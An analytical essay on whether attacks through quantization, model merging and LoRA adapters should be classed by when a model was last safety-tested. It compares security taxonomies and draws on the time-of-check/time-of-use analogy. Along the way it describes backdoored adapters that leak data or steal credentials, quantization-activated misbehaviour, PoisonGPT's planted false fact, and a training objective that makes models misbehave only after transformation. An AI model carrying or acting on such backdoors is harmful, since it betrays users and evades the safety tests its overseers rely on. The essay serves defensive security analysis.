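# Should attacks through model quantization, merging and adapters be classed by when the model was last safety-tested?

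## Safety evaluation, later changes to a model, and the proposed stage

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers. A developer sets those numbers by training, tests the model for harmful behaviour and then releases it. Anyone can download an open model, and many people change it before they use it. They compress it to fit their hardware, blend it with other models, or attach a small add-on file that adapts it to one task. Attackers can exploit all of these steps to make a model that passed its safety tests behave harmfully when it is finally run. Published taxonomies sort attacks on AI by the stage of a model's life, but they differ on where these attacks belong. One proposal gives them their own stage, which covers changes made to a model's numbers after its last safety test.

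### From training to download

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed and released the open model Gemma 4 31B in a fairly ordinary way. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers pre-trained it on web documents, code and images, using 10,240 of Google's own chips, and then tuned it to follow instructions. They ran automated and human safety tests, and released it under a licence that lets anyone modify it. The tuned version, *gemma-4-31B-it*, is on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

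At 16 bits per number, the model needs 64.0 GB of memory, more than most personal computers have. Google DeepMind also publishes a 4-bit version that needs 19.2 GB. A user with a good workstation might instead use Ollama, a program that runs models locally, to download "gemma4:31b" with one command. The file is 19 to 20 GB. Ollama shows a table of benchmark results beside it, including a score of 85.2% on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that score for its own release.

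Google DeepMind does not state the precision of the file the safety testers ran. If they ran the 16-bit weights, their result applies to a file more than three times the size of the one on the user's disk. If they ran the official 4-bit version, the user may still have a different file, because Ollama's listing does not include the compression method or who applied it. The user's copy may have been tested, but the user cannot tell from the listing.

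Other copies are further from the original. The Hugging Face page *gemma4 31b it GGUF* offers twelve compressed versions of the same model and states that the scores listed are Google's for the original, "not our own measurements". Those scores also measure quality rather than safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) observes that people often screen compressed models for quality first and test them for safety later, if at all.

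### Weights and three ways to change them

The numbers in the file are the model's weights. The model multiplies its input by them, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion weights. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed unless somebody edits them. Below, W stands for one layer's table of weights.

"Full precision" means the weights as trained, usually at 16 or 32 bits each. **Quantization** stores them with fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. Four bits allow only sixteen. If W is the original weights and Q(W) the rounded ones, the rounding error is Q(W) − W, which is small for any single weight but spread over the whole model. Google's developer documentation describes two methods. Post-training quantization compresses a finished model, while quantization-aware training simulates the rounding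 during training so that the model learns to compensate. Quantization can therefore come before or after a safety test. A developer who uses quantization-aware training can test the compressed version before release, but a user who rounds a downloaded model does so after the developer's tests.

**Merging** combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, with no further training. It works for models that share an ancestor, because their tables then have the same shape and their entries correspond. A common recipe starts from the shared base and adds a weighted share of each descendant's difference from it:

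W_merged = W_base + λ₁(W₁ − W_base) + λ₂(W₂ − W_base)

The person merging picks λ₁ and λ₂. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in a model tuned for medicine and 0.46 in a model tuned for code. With both λs at one half, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52, the average of the two tuned models. Other choices give a model that is closer to one tuned model or exaggerates what both learned. Merging produces a new set of weights that the makers of the two tuned models may never have seen or tested.

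An **adapter** leaves the base alone. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, set out in the standard notation. The trainer freezes W, a table of d by k numbers, and learns two thin tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), with r much smaller than d and k. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the adapted layer uses W + BA. For an input x it computes

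(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

A 4,096 by 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter's two thin tables with r = 16 hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. People can therefore share adapters as small separate files and load several on one copy of the base model. If the owner has compressed the base model, the working combination is Q(W) + BA, so an adapter trained with the weights W runs with Q(W) instead.

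### What a safety evaluation measures

In a safety evaluation, testers give a model a sample of possible inputs, and people or automated graders judge how often the outputs break a policy. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the content that the policies for Gemma 4 aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as promoting suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Testers tried text and image inputs on every model size, with the external safety filters switched off so that the results would reflect the model itself. They found "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals.

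A safety test result is evidence about one set of weights, run in one way, on a finite list of inputs. It cannot rule out a bad output to an input that nobody tried. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The taxonomy still recommends testing before deployment, since testing can close off many routes of attack and increase the effort required.

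Approval is a decision based on this evidence. Google DeepMind commits to sharing models only when confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, and a company that installs the model makes a similar judgement, perhaps with tests of its own. Both use results from the tested model to judge the model that people will run. This is safe if the two are the same file, but otherwise they must also assume that any changes made in between did not affect the relevant behaviour.

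That assumption has little support for adapters, merges and compressed copies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) write in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the field lacks reliable certificates that an aligned model, meaning one trained to behave as its developers intend, stays aligned after adapter merging, quantization or local fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can also exploit widely used quantization methods to produce a model that looks benign at full precision but is harmful when quantized.

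### The proposal, and the three moments inside it

The proposal is to define a stage for attacks through quantization, merging and adapters by when they occur. These attacks change a model's weights, as training does, but they do so after someone has evaluated and approved the model.

A model may go through many tests, so "last evaluation" here means the most recent safety test whose result someone relies on to release, approve or use the model. Suppose a hospital downloads a 4-bit copy of a model and relies on the developer's tests of the 16-bit original. The compression then comes after the last evaluation, and an attack that works through it belongs to the stage. If the hospital runs its own safety tests on the 4-bit copy and relies on those, the same compression comes before the last evaluation, and the attack no longer belongs to the stage. This movable boundary is useful to a security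 team because it depends on whether the test evidence is about the model in use, though one would expect a lifecycle stage to fall in the same place for everybody.

The proposal covers adapters only if "the model's weights" means the combination that runs, W + BA, because an adapter leaves every number in the base file unchanged. It excludes a later change to the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that such a change can alter how a model handles dangerous strings. It includes malicious fine-tuning of a released model, which uses none of the three techniques the proposal lists. A rule based on technique would give different answers in these cases, and so would a rule based on who can reach which files. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues,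 2026) uses a rule close to the second and places quantization and merging in a stage before evaluation.

The word "change" is a harder problem, because an attack of this kind can involve two changes, often made by different people, and the proposal as worded treats them as one. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the two changes are separate. A malicious provider publishes an adapter that sorts content into safe and unsafe. A company loads it on a trusted base model at full precision, checks its decisions, finds no problems and approves it. The company then quantizes the base model to save memory, as planned, and the adapter begins to pass prohibited requests as safe. The attacker did not tamper with the base model, the quantization or the company's systems.

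There are three moments here:

- the *planted change*, when the attacker trains the adapter to misbehave beside a rounded base;
- the *last evaluation*, when the company checks the adapter at full precision;
- the *activating step*, when the company, quite innocently, quantizes the base.

The malicious change came before the evaluation. Read literally, then, a rule about malicious changes "after the model was evaluated and approved" excludes one of the attacks that the proposal most needs to cover. The rule works better if it asks about dependence: an attack belongs to the stage if it depends on some modification of the weights after the last evaluation, whoever makes that modification and whatever their motive. This is the timing criterion in its usable form. The two readings agree in some cases and part in others:

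| Course of events | Is the planted change after the last evaluation? | Does the attack depend on a later modification? |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker alters a released model and uploads it again; a user runs it on the strength of the original tests | Yes | Yes |
| An attacker plants a change; a tester passes the model; a user compresses or merges it, and the harm appears | No | Yes |
| An attacker plants a change; a user compresses the model; a tester then examines the compressed copy | No | No |
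| An attacker plants a response to a secret phrase; a tester passes the model; a user runs it unmodified, and someone types the phrase | No | No |

An ordinary backdoor, triggered by a secret phrase, falls just outside the class. A model with such a backdoor can pass every test and do harm later, but its weights don't change after testing. The tester examined the right file and missed the backdoor, and re-testing that file with the same inputs would miss it again. In the compression case, by contrast, running the same tests on the compressed copy may reveal the harmful behaviour.

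### Time-of-check to time-of-use

Software security already has a class of flaw defined by timing relative to a check. It is called "time-of-check time-of-use", or TOCTOU, and is entry *CWE-367* in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a community list, hosted by MITRE, of the kinds of mistake that make software and hardware vulnerable. In a TOCTOU flaw, a program checks a resource before using it, but the resource can change in between so that the result of the check no longer holds.

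In MITRE's file-permission example, a program with full administrator rights handles files on behalf of ordinary users. Before writing to a file, it calls access() to check whether the user may write there, and the function correctly reports that the user may. The program then calls fopen() to open the file. Both functions take the file's name, and nothing guarantees that the name still points to the same file at the second call. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a protected one between the two calls, the program operates on the protected file with administrator rights.

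The comparison fits models especially well in one respect, since "gemma4:31b" is also a name. A safety result, a benchmark table and a reputation attach to the name, but what runs is whichever file the name currently delivers. The entry is also a precedent for classing flaws by timing when the techniques overlap. MITRE notes that TOCTOU flaws do not always involve symbolic links (the kind of link in the example) and that not every flaw with symbolic links is a TOCTOU flaw. Someone who favours the timing criterion would argue that quantization is similar, since some attacks in the class use it, others do not, and some attacks outside the class use it too. One of MITRE's remedies, checking the resource again, also applies to models and would mean testing the compressed or merged model itself.

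Other parts of the comparison are weaker. MITRE files CWE-367 under race conditions, flaws in which the outcome depends on which process acts first. The gap in the file example may last a fraction of a second, and some of the standard advice is to shorten it. The gap between a model's safety test and its use can last months, an attacker does not need precise timing, and shortening the gap would achieve little. Another remedy is to lock the resource before the check so that it cannot change before use. A cryptographic fingerprint can do this for a model file, but users quantize models on purpose, and a quantized copy has a different fingerprint by design. A lock that prevented quantization would make the model useless to anyone without 64 GB of memory.

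The attacker does not have to act between the safety test and the model's use. According to MITRE, the weakness matters for security when an attacker can affect the resource during that gap. The adapter's provider does so only indirectly, by preparing in advance for a step that the victim takes alone. MITRE's basic definition still covers this case, since it requires only that the resource's state can change in a way that invalidates the check. But the attack does not fit the familiar picture of an intruder swapping files, so a defender who watches for intruders after the safety test will see only the company's own engineers compressing a model.

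A safety evaluation also differs from an access() check in that it gives an estimate, while access() gives a definite answer about permission at that instant. Swapping the file makes that answer worthless. Rounding a model's weights may leave most of the safety estimate accurate, since a compressed model usually still behaves much like the original, or it may invalidate the part that mattered. Knowing that the evaluation is out of date isn't enough to tell which has happened. Someone has to measure the modified model or have good grounds for thinking that this particular modification could not have changed the result.

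## How published lifecycle taxonomies place compression, merging and adapters

Security teams use lifecycle taxonomies to decide who should check what, and when. Most schemes have an obvious place for a poisoned training set or a malicious prompt. They differ on where they place the compression, merging or adapting of a finished model, partly because some organisations take these steps before the safety test and others take them after it.

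### Training and deployment in the NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has two stages. In the training stage, an attacker may control some of the data, the code or the model's parameters. In the deployment stage, the attacker manipulates the model's inputs or queries it for private information. For language models, training includes both the initial training and any later fine-tuning, while deployment attacks target the running model, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. Developers usually test a model between the two stages, but the taxonomy does not use the test as a boundary.

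Neither stage fits a user who rounds the weights of a downloaded model, because the user isn't training anything and no attacker is feeding the model inputs. Vassilev and colleagues classify maliciously built third-party models as "model poisoning", a supply chain attack with its own identifier. They discuss quantized models only in the closing discussion of open challenges, where they mention the attack that quantization activates and advise organisations to monitor quantized models continuously. Their index of attacks has no entry for this attack, so a team that works through the index could easily miss it.

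A diagram in the same document shows a company choosing a language model, adapting it by prompting or fine-tuning, evaluating it, and then optimising and deploying it. Quantization is a standard way to optimise a model for use, so it would come after the evaluation. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an evaluation measures vulnerabilities at one moment, and that the result may change with new attacks, more data or improved model capabilities. Compression is not on that list, and it rarely improves capabilities.

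### A lifecycle drawn along the attack surface

Batzolis and colleagues object that NIST's single training phase hides differences that matter for security. Their model has 32 stages in four layers: Data, Model, Distribution and Application. They start a new stage where there is a material change in who could attack, which files or data are exposed, or how people gain access to them. For example, they separate supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, from alignment, which trains it on people's preferences between answers. Both are further training, but the people who curate the examples could poison fine-tuning, while the people who rank the answers could poison alignment.

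The Model layer runs as follows:

- 2.1 Acquisition
- 2.2 Pre-training
- 2.3 Supervised fine-tuning
- 2.4 Alignment
- 2.5 Optimization
- 2.6 Evaluation
- 2.7 Packaging
- 2.8 Signing
- 2.9 Red teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose

Batzolis and colleagues made optimization a separate stage, which covers quantization, merging and pruning (removing weights to make a model smaller). They separated it because quantization can activate hidden behaviour and averaging weights can carry a backdoor from a compromised model into a merged one.

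The order suits a developer who compresses a model and then tests it. Suppose the developer rounds the weights to 4 bits, evaluates the 4-bit file, packages and signs it, and gives it to a red team. If rounding has activated something harmful, it is present in the file during both tests, though the testers may still miss it. The last evaluation is the red teaming at 2.9, followed by release to a public registry at 3.1, where strangers first get access to the file. For this developer, a boundary based on the last test falls in the same place as one based on the attack surface.

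When a user downloads a signed 16-bit release and quantizes it at home, the step falls under Optimization (stage 2.5) by name, but it happens after stages 2.6 to 2.9 and after the file has passed through the Distribution layer. An analyst who files it under 2.5 will assume that evaluation and red teaming come later, when the only tests the user relies on have already been done.

The scheme has no stage for a model that somebody has optimised and put to use without a new evaluation. A defender could reasonably reply that the stranger has begun a new pass through the pipeline, in which they acquire the model (2.1), optimise it (2.5) and evaluate it (2.6). On that reading the order is good advice, but the attack succeeds against people who don't follow it.

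The scheme's own principle supports splitting Optimization into two stages. The likely attackers are insiders and tool suppliers when a developer quantizes its own model in-house, but could be anyone who can upload a model when a stranger quantizes a downloaded copy. The exposed files and the form of access also differ. These differences are at least as large as those between fine-tuning and alignment. Batzolis and colleagues call their principle a "guiding heuristic" and concede that it may draw too few distinctions where there is little research, so they could add a stage without abandoning it. The closest existing stage, Updates (3.4), covers changes that arrive through an established channel, often without manual review. It does not obviously cover changes that users make to their own copies.

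### Post-tuning, supply chain and the word "packaging"

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the proposal because it sorts attacks on fine-tuning into phases before, during and after tuning. The post-tuning phase covers what people do with a fine-tuned model or adapter once it exists, including merging weights, mounting adapters and distributing the results. Quantization is also done to a trained model, although the survey does not list it among the phase's techniques.

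The post-tuning phase begins when training ends, regardless of when the model is safety-tested. Tampering with an adapter is therefore a post-tuning attack whether it happens the day before the adapter's safety test or the day after. The phase also depends on whose tuning is meant. Someone who alters a finished model and publishes it is working after tuning, but the altered model is a pre-tuning threat to the next person who fine-tunes it. Li, Liu and colleagues use the phases to organise the literature and do not claim that they are mutually exclusive. The phase still matters in practice because, in their experiments, defences designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.

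Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. Their "packaging, distribution, and supply chain" stage covers tampered weights, malicious adapters, manipulated tokenizers and code that runs when a model loads. The defences they recommend for this stage mostly concern file integrity: signatures, cryptographic fingerprints and loading models in isolation. They warn about adapter merging and quantization in the section on alignment, where they recommend rerunning a stable set of safety prompts after any fine-tuning or adapter update.

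The choice between those two sets of defences can decide whether some attacks are caught. The moderation adapter that Li and colleagues built reaches the victim exactly as its maker intended, so it would pass a signature check. Safety prompts could expose it, but only if the company runs them on the quantized base. A reader who looks up adapters only under supply chain would find the less useful defence, although Hashemi Natanzi and Tang pair malicious adapters with safety regression tests in a separate table of attackers.

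"Packaging" also means different things in different schemes. Batzolis and colleagues treat it as one narrow step, separate from signing and distribution, that comes before red teaming. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include it in a heading that covers most of the steps between the developer and the user. RAND's threat description *Model Manipulation* lists it with building a model and writing it to a file, as technical processes an attacker might tamper with. RAND's own category spans several stages and includes insiders and stolen credentials. A new stage called "packaging" would therefore suggest different dates and attackers to different readers.

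OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, avoids the problem by having no stages in its list for language model applications. The entry *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* puts malicious adapters, merging, format-conversion services and direct tampering with weights under a single risk. OWASP warns that merging "can be exploited to bypass reviews", which is close to the idea behind the timing criterion. But the entry, a checklist of dangers and precautions, does not distinguish a merge that somebody reviewed afterwards from one that nobody did.

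### The search for a boundary at the last test

None of these schemes uses the last evaluation as a boundary, though some older ones come close. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) makes model testing a separate step between training and deployment, but it divides defences into those applied before and after deployment, so testing falls in the first group. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) defines post-training attacks as those made after training ends and before deployment. A safety test would normally fall within that interval, so tampering during it gets the same label whether it happens before or after the test.

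The closest match is in *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ETH Zurich that groups quantization, pruning and merging as "deployment-time model transformations". Zhan and colleagues assume that users download a model, trust the evaluation report for the released version, and then transform it, so every attack in the group takes effect after the model's last safety test. However, they define these transformations as ones that make a trained model more efficient or more capable without training it further. This excludes fine-tuning by the user, even though they cite an attack that fine-tuning activates.

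Li and colleagues call the gap that their adapter exploits the "audit-deployment mismatch". They define it by the lack of a repeat test, but the term describes the conditions for one attack, not a lifecycle stage.

Batzolis and colleagues compared their model with twelve other frameworks, including the five-phase European standard ETSI EN 304 223. They found that phase boundaries usually followed engineering workflow or regulatory logic. They were not looking for a boundary at the last safety test, so this is only indirect evidence that the twelve lack one. ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance also publish lifecycles, and one of those may use such a boundary, but no published example has been found so far.

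### Timing, technique and attack surface

The timing criterion has two rivals. Under the *technique criterion*, an attack belongs to the stage if it uses quantization, merging or an adapter, whenever that happens. The *attack-surface criterion* is the rule that Batzolis and colleagues follow. The three often disagree:

| Case | Does the attack use one of the three techniques? | Does the attack surface change between test and use? | Does the attack depend on a modification after the last test? |
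|---|---|---|---|
| A developer unknowingly compresses a poisoned model, tests the compressed copy and runs it in-house | Yes | No | No |
| A company tests a malicious adapter at full precision, then compresses the base itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| A user compresses a poisoned download, relying on tests of the release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user prunes the same download, relying on the same tests | No | Yes | Yes |
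| An attacker fine-tunes a released model and uploads it again; users rely on the original tests | No | Yes | Yes |

A useful rule should give one answer for each attack, stay stable as techniques change, and tell a defender what to do.

The technique criterion is the easiest to apply, since an analyst needs to know only what somebody did to the model and can ignore the history of its tests. Its weakness is the list. Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this with a single attack that several techniques can activate. They trained a model, with weights θ, to make the following sum small:

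L_benign(θ) + Σ c_T · L_malicious(T(θ))

The first term is low when the untouched model behaves well. Each further term is low when the model misbehaves after a transformation T, and c_T sets how much that transformation counts. Running every compression and merging method during training would be impractical, so Zhan and colleagues replaced T(θ) with θ + δ, where δ is a cheap imitation of what the transformation does to the weights. For quantization, δ is random noise scaled to the size of the weights in each layer. For pruning, it deletes the smallest weights or drops whole blocks of layers at random. Merging is harder because the attacker doesn't know the other model. If the user keeps a share α of the attacker's model, merging shrinks its difference from the common base θ₀ and adds something unknown, so they used

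δ = −(1 − α)(θ − θ₀) + noise

They tried this on four language models with three kinds of bad behaviour: complying with unsafe requests, inserting a brand name into answers, and responding to a backdoor. For each pairing of model and behaviour, they trained one attacked model and put it through thirteen transformations, which makes 156 combinations. In 137 of them, the transformed model showed the intended behaviour at least 20% of the time. That is a modest threshold for an attack, but it would be a serious failure rate in a model that had passed its safety test. The attack also worked through some compression methods they had not trained it for.

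A rule that lists quantization, merging and adapters would include this attack when a user quantizes the model and exclude it when another user prunes the same file. Adding pruning would fix that case, but the list would need another update when a new compression method became popular. Technique labels help a defender choose tools, since some scanners look for backdoors in adapter weights and don't work on a merged model. But the labels don't show who needs to test again. The developer in the first row of the table and the company in the second get the same label, but only the company is relying on a test of different weights.

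The attack-surface criterion depends less on the choice of compression method, because the same people can reach a file whether its owner rounds the weights or prunes them. It also helps defenders decide whom to guard against. Batzolis and colleagues point out, for instance, that filters on inputs and outputs help against malicious users, while outsiders who tamper with suppliers require different controls. The criterion is less good at placing an attack at a single stage. Batzolis and colleagues assign attacks that hid malicious code in model files on Hugging Face to a range, from Packaging (2.7) to Distribution (3.2).

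The company in the second row poses a more serious difficulty. It downloaded the adapter before the test. Between the test and use, the same engineers work on the same files with the same access, so the attack surface doesn't change and no new stage begins. But during this period the test result stops applying to the model in use.

The timing criterion identifies that moment whichever compression method the engineers chose. It also implies that a team should test the model in the form that will run, as Zhan and colleagues recommend. The team would still need the other two kinds of analysis to work out who the attacker might be and how to keep a malicious file out.

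The timing criterion does worst at giving each attack a single classification. As the hospital example showed, the boundary depends on which test people rely on, and it also depends on what counts as a test. If a user tries ten harmful prompts on a compressed copy, sees ten refusals and relies on them, those prompts become the last evaluation. An attack they fail to detect then drops out of the class, although the user knows hardly more than before. A workable version would need a minimum standard, for instance that the new test covers the same behaviours as the one it replaces. Even then, an analyst needs a record of which file the testers examined, and public listings often lack one.

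### Where a timing-defined stage would end

The stage starts at the last evaluation. The 2024 definition of post-training attacks ends at deployment, but many changes to weights happen later. OWASP notes that popular serving platforms let people download adapters and apply them to a deployed model. Providers also send updates to running systems. If the stage ended at deployment, it would include a malicious adapter loaded before the service opened but exclude the same adapter loaded afterward, even though the test evidence would be equally out of date in both cases.

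A better end point is the next safety test that covers the modified model and whose result someone relies on. If nobody runs such a test, the stage lasts until people stop using that copy. This follows from the definition, but unlike the stages in the other schemes, this one describes whether someone has modified a particular copy since its last test. Supervised fine-tuning has a fixed place in a sequence, whereas a copy could enter and leave this stage many times. If a company changes adapters every week and tests every three months, its model would be in this stage for most of the year. Two copies of the same release could also be in different stages on the same day because only one owner compressed the file.

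*Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a survey concerned mainly with image classifiers, classes direct edits to a model's weights as post-training attacks, and flips of individual bits in the memory of the device running the model as deployment-stage attacks. A single flip can change a weight greatly. For example, flipping the top bit of a weight stored as the 8-bit integer 5 turns it into −123.

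A bit-flip attack can have the same structure as the quantization attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes models that Dong and colleagues prepared to appear benign until one bit flips during deployment and activates a backdoor. The attacker plants a change, the model passes a test, and a later modification of the weights makes the harm appear, so the timing criterion as worded includes this attack.

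There is a practical case for leaving out attacks that corrupt weights in memory. An owner can test a quantized model before using it, but cannot test in advance for a fault that an attacker will cause later. Checking the stored file would not help either, because the file never changes. The remedy is to protect the hardware, and Wu and colleagues' split already separates the two situations. A definition based on timing cannot simply separate files from memory, however, because some software quantizes weights as it loads them and never writes a compressed file to disk. It would have to separate changes to what the operator loads, or to how the software loads it, from corruption of the weights once they are in memory. That distinction depends on the kind of access the attacker has, so it would have to come from the attack-surface criterion.

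## PoisonGPT: a released model altered and uploaded again

In the simplest attack in the proposed stage, the attacker takes a model that somebody else has tested and released, changes its weights, and publishes the result for anyone to download. Both readings of the timing rule include this attack because the malicious change comes after the original's tests. The user doesn't have to compress or merge anything for the harm to appear.

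### One false fact in GPT-J-6B

In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing tools to trace where models come from, demonstrated such an attack. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer "Yuri Gagarin" when asked who first landed on the moon. Its other answers stayed normal. They uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h", and described a scenario in which a school downloads it to build a history tutor.

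Huynh and Hardouin ran both versions on ToxiGen, a benchmark of how models handle hateful statements about minority groups. Accuracy differed by 0.1%, and this is the only score they give. They concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit, because the altered copy would also have met any pass mark that the original met on this test. The evidence for that is thin, since ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing. One would expect nearly equal scores however easy the edit was to find, and a single question about Apollo 11 would have exposed it. Their argument that testers would constantly have to think of new benchmarks is stronger, since nobody can check every fact in advance.

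A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but did not reveal that the model was rigged. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security publicly admitted that the model was malicious. OWASP overstates the episode by listing it as an actual attack that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. Huynh and Hardouin discuss screening uploads only as something Hugging Face might do. The one barrier they mention is that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, and they avoided it by using a misspelling.

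PoisonGPT is also dated, and is a poor measure of what direct editing can do to a current model. Li, Liu and colleagues, in their 2026 survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle, tested BadEdit, a related attack that edits weights directly, on three open models with one to four billion weights. Its inventors had reported near-perfect success on GPT-2. On the undefended newer models, the attacker's trigger word changed the answer 40% of the time in the most successful of six combinations of model and task, 21% and 11% in two others, and almost never in the remaining three. The comparison with PoisonGPT is inexact, because BadEdit plants a response to a trigger word rather than a false fact. Two of the three models were also close to guessing on ordinary inputs, which makes their results hard to interpret.

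The order of events fits the timing criterion well, but it is less clear that anyone relied on a safety test, because the school in the story chooses GPT-J-6B for its effectiveness. If the school had relied on a safety evaluation of the original model, the attack would plainly belong to the stage. If it had relied instead on a ToxiGen score for the altered copy, the attack would fall outside the stage, even though the students would still get the wrong answer. A new test therefore has to meet a minimum standard before it counts as the last evaluation.

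### Fine-tunes and adapters for trusted base models

An attacker doesn't need to impersonate anybody if people want the modified model for its own sake. In one of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to remove its main safety features and excel at insurance work, while keeping its scores on safety benchmarks high. The attacker then uploads it to Hugging Face and exploits users' trust in those benchmarks. This attack belongs in the stage only if users rely on tests of the original model, because scores for the fine-tuned model come from testing the file they use.

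Adapters make this kind of distribution easy because they are small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *LoRA-as-an-Attack!* that an adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, takes up about 10 MB, compared with 14 GB for the model. Their attacker publishes an adapter that helps with programming or mathematics but also carries a hidden behaviour, and relies on the adapter's usefulness to spread it. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the base model scored 0.174 and a harmless adapter raised that to 0.198. Two malicious versions scored 0.220 and 0.194. One made answers about Joe Biden much more negative, cutting a positivity score from 73 to 30 out of 100. The other inserted the word "Amazon" into 85% of answers to questions about OpenAI. A user who checked only the programming score would have seen an improvement over the base model in both cases.

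The same project, later renamed LoRATK, extended the threat to adapters that other people had published. The attacker trains one harmful adapter, merges it with many of these useful ones and offers the combinations for download. In 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues replicated the attack on two models already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct refused 98–99% of a set of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% after it. Its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell by about one percentage point, too little for most users to notice.

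The result for the other model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, is much weaker evidence. It complied with 95–96% of the harmful requests after the merge, but it had refused only 0–2% of them beforehand, so the merge had hardly any safety behaviour to remove. Li, Liu and colleagues also counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which shows whether the model declined but not whether its answer would help a criminal. They gave no separate refusal rate for harmful requests without the attacker's trigger, so it is uncertain whether an ordinary safety test of the merged Qwen model would have revealed the change.

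In September 2026 the software company Red Hat reproduced another published attack, in which a 35 MB adapter makes an office assistant leak confidential data. The base model behaved properly on all four test prompts. With the adapter loaded, the assistant still handled an ordinary email and a public question correctly, but when a prompt contained confidential drug research, it sent the data to an outside address and gave the user a normal-looking reply. The test used only four prompts and a very small model, so it is only an illustration, and Red Hat sells the platform that it recommends as protection. The example does show how people can come to trust an adapter that nobody has examined because its base model was tested.

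Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, made the harmful behaviour depend on how the model is used. They assume an attacker who wants secrets such as passwords and access keys, and who can publish a model but cannot access the victim's computers, instructions or network settings. They adapted Qwen3-8B to be harmless as a plain chatbot but to steal a secret when software gives it a tool for running commands. It does this once, at the start of the conversation, and then answers the user's question as usual.

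The model behaved as the attacker intended in all 45 tested combinations of software format and operating conditions, including staying quiet when it had no tools. In 20 further trials, it went ahead with the theft every time despite instructions that should have prevented it. It also passed all 12 ordinary tasks, while the unmodified model passed 11. The study covers one model at one size, and in a software format absent from its training, the model attempted the theft in only two of nine cases.

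The timing criterion classes the attack in this model differently depending on which version was tested. If a company installs the model on the strength of tests of the original Qwen3-8B, the attack depends on a later change to the weights and belongs to the stage. If the company tests the adapted model as a chatbot, approves it and then connects it to tools, the weights don't change after the test, so the attack falls outside the stage, as ordinary backdoors do. The company therefore has to test the adapted model itself, with the tools it will have in use. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend varying the tools, the wording of the instructions and the point in the conversation. In their own checks, they once passed a version that worked only with certain prompts, because they had tried too few kinds.

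### Different techniques, the same position in time

All these attacks can be written the same way when the victim relies on tests of the original model. If W is a matrix of weights in that model and Δ is the attacker's change to it, the victim has test results for W but runs W + Δ. In PoisonGPT, Δ alters one fact. In full fine-tuning, Δ usually changes nearly every weight. With an adapter, Δ is the product of two matrices, B and A, which arrive in a separate file.

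The technique criterion includes the malicious adapters but not PoisonGPT or OWASP's insurance model, because neither involves quantization, merging or an adapter. It is harder to apply when the attacker adds the adapter's update, BA, to the original weights, W, and uploads the sum as a complete model of the same shape as the original. Haryati and Zychlinski's attacker may publish either the adapter or the complete model, and the outputs are essentially the same. An analyst who knows the complete model's history could call it a merge, but to someone who has only the file it looks like any other fine-tune.

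In all these cases, the user needs to find out who published the file and test W + Δ before relying on it. The attack technique does affect how well some tools work. PEFTGuard, a scanner that looks for signs of tampering in adapter weights, achieved near-perfect accuracy on 13,300 adapters, according to Li, Liu and colleagues. But it detected none of the adapters made by CBA, a later attack that spreads the harmful change more carefully. Such a scanner is worth running, but a clean result can't replace a test of the combined model.

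### Hashes and signatures

One could object that the school didn't need a new safety test, only a way to tell that it had the wrong file. A file's hash, its cryptographic fingerprint, changes if even one weight does. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains how publishers can use hashes to make changes detectable. The publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list with a cryptographic key. The user verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and checks that they match the list.

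Google (2023) argued on its security blog that signatures make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because the tampered model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to the attacker. Huynh and Hardouin also call for proof of provenance, a record of where a model came from and how it was made, though their company was about to launch a product for this. On this view, PoisonGPT was a provenance failure that OWASP's supply chain category already covers, and a new stage based on when the model was last safety-tested would add nothing.

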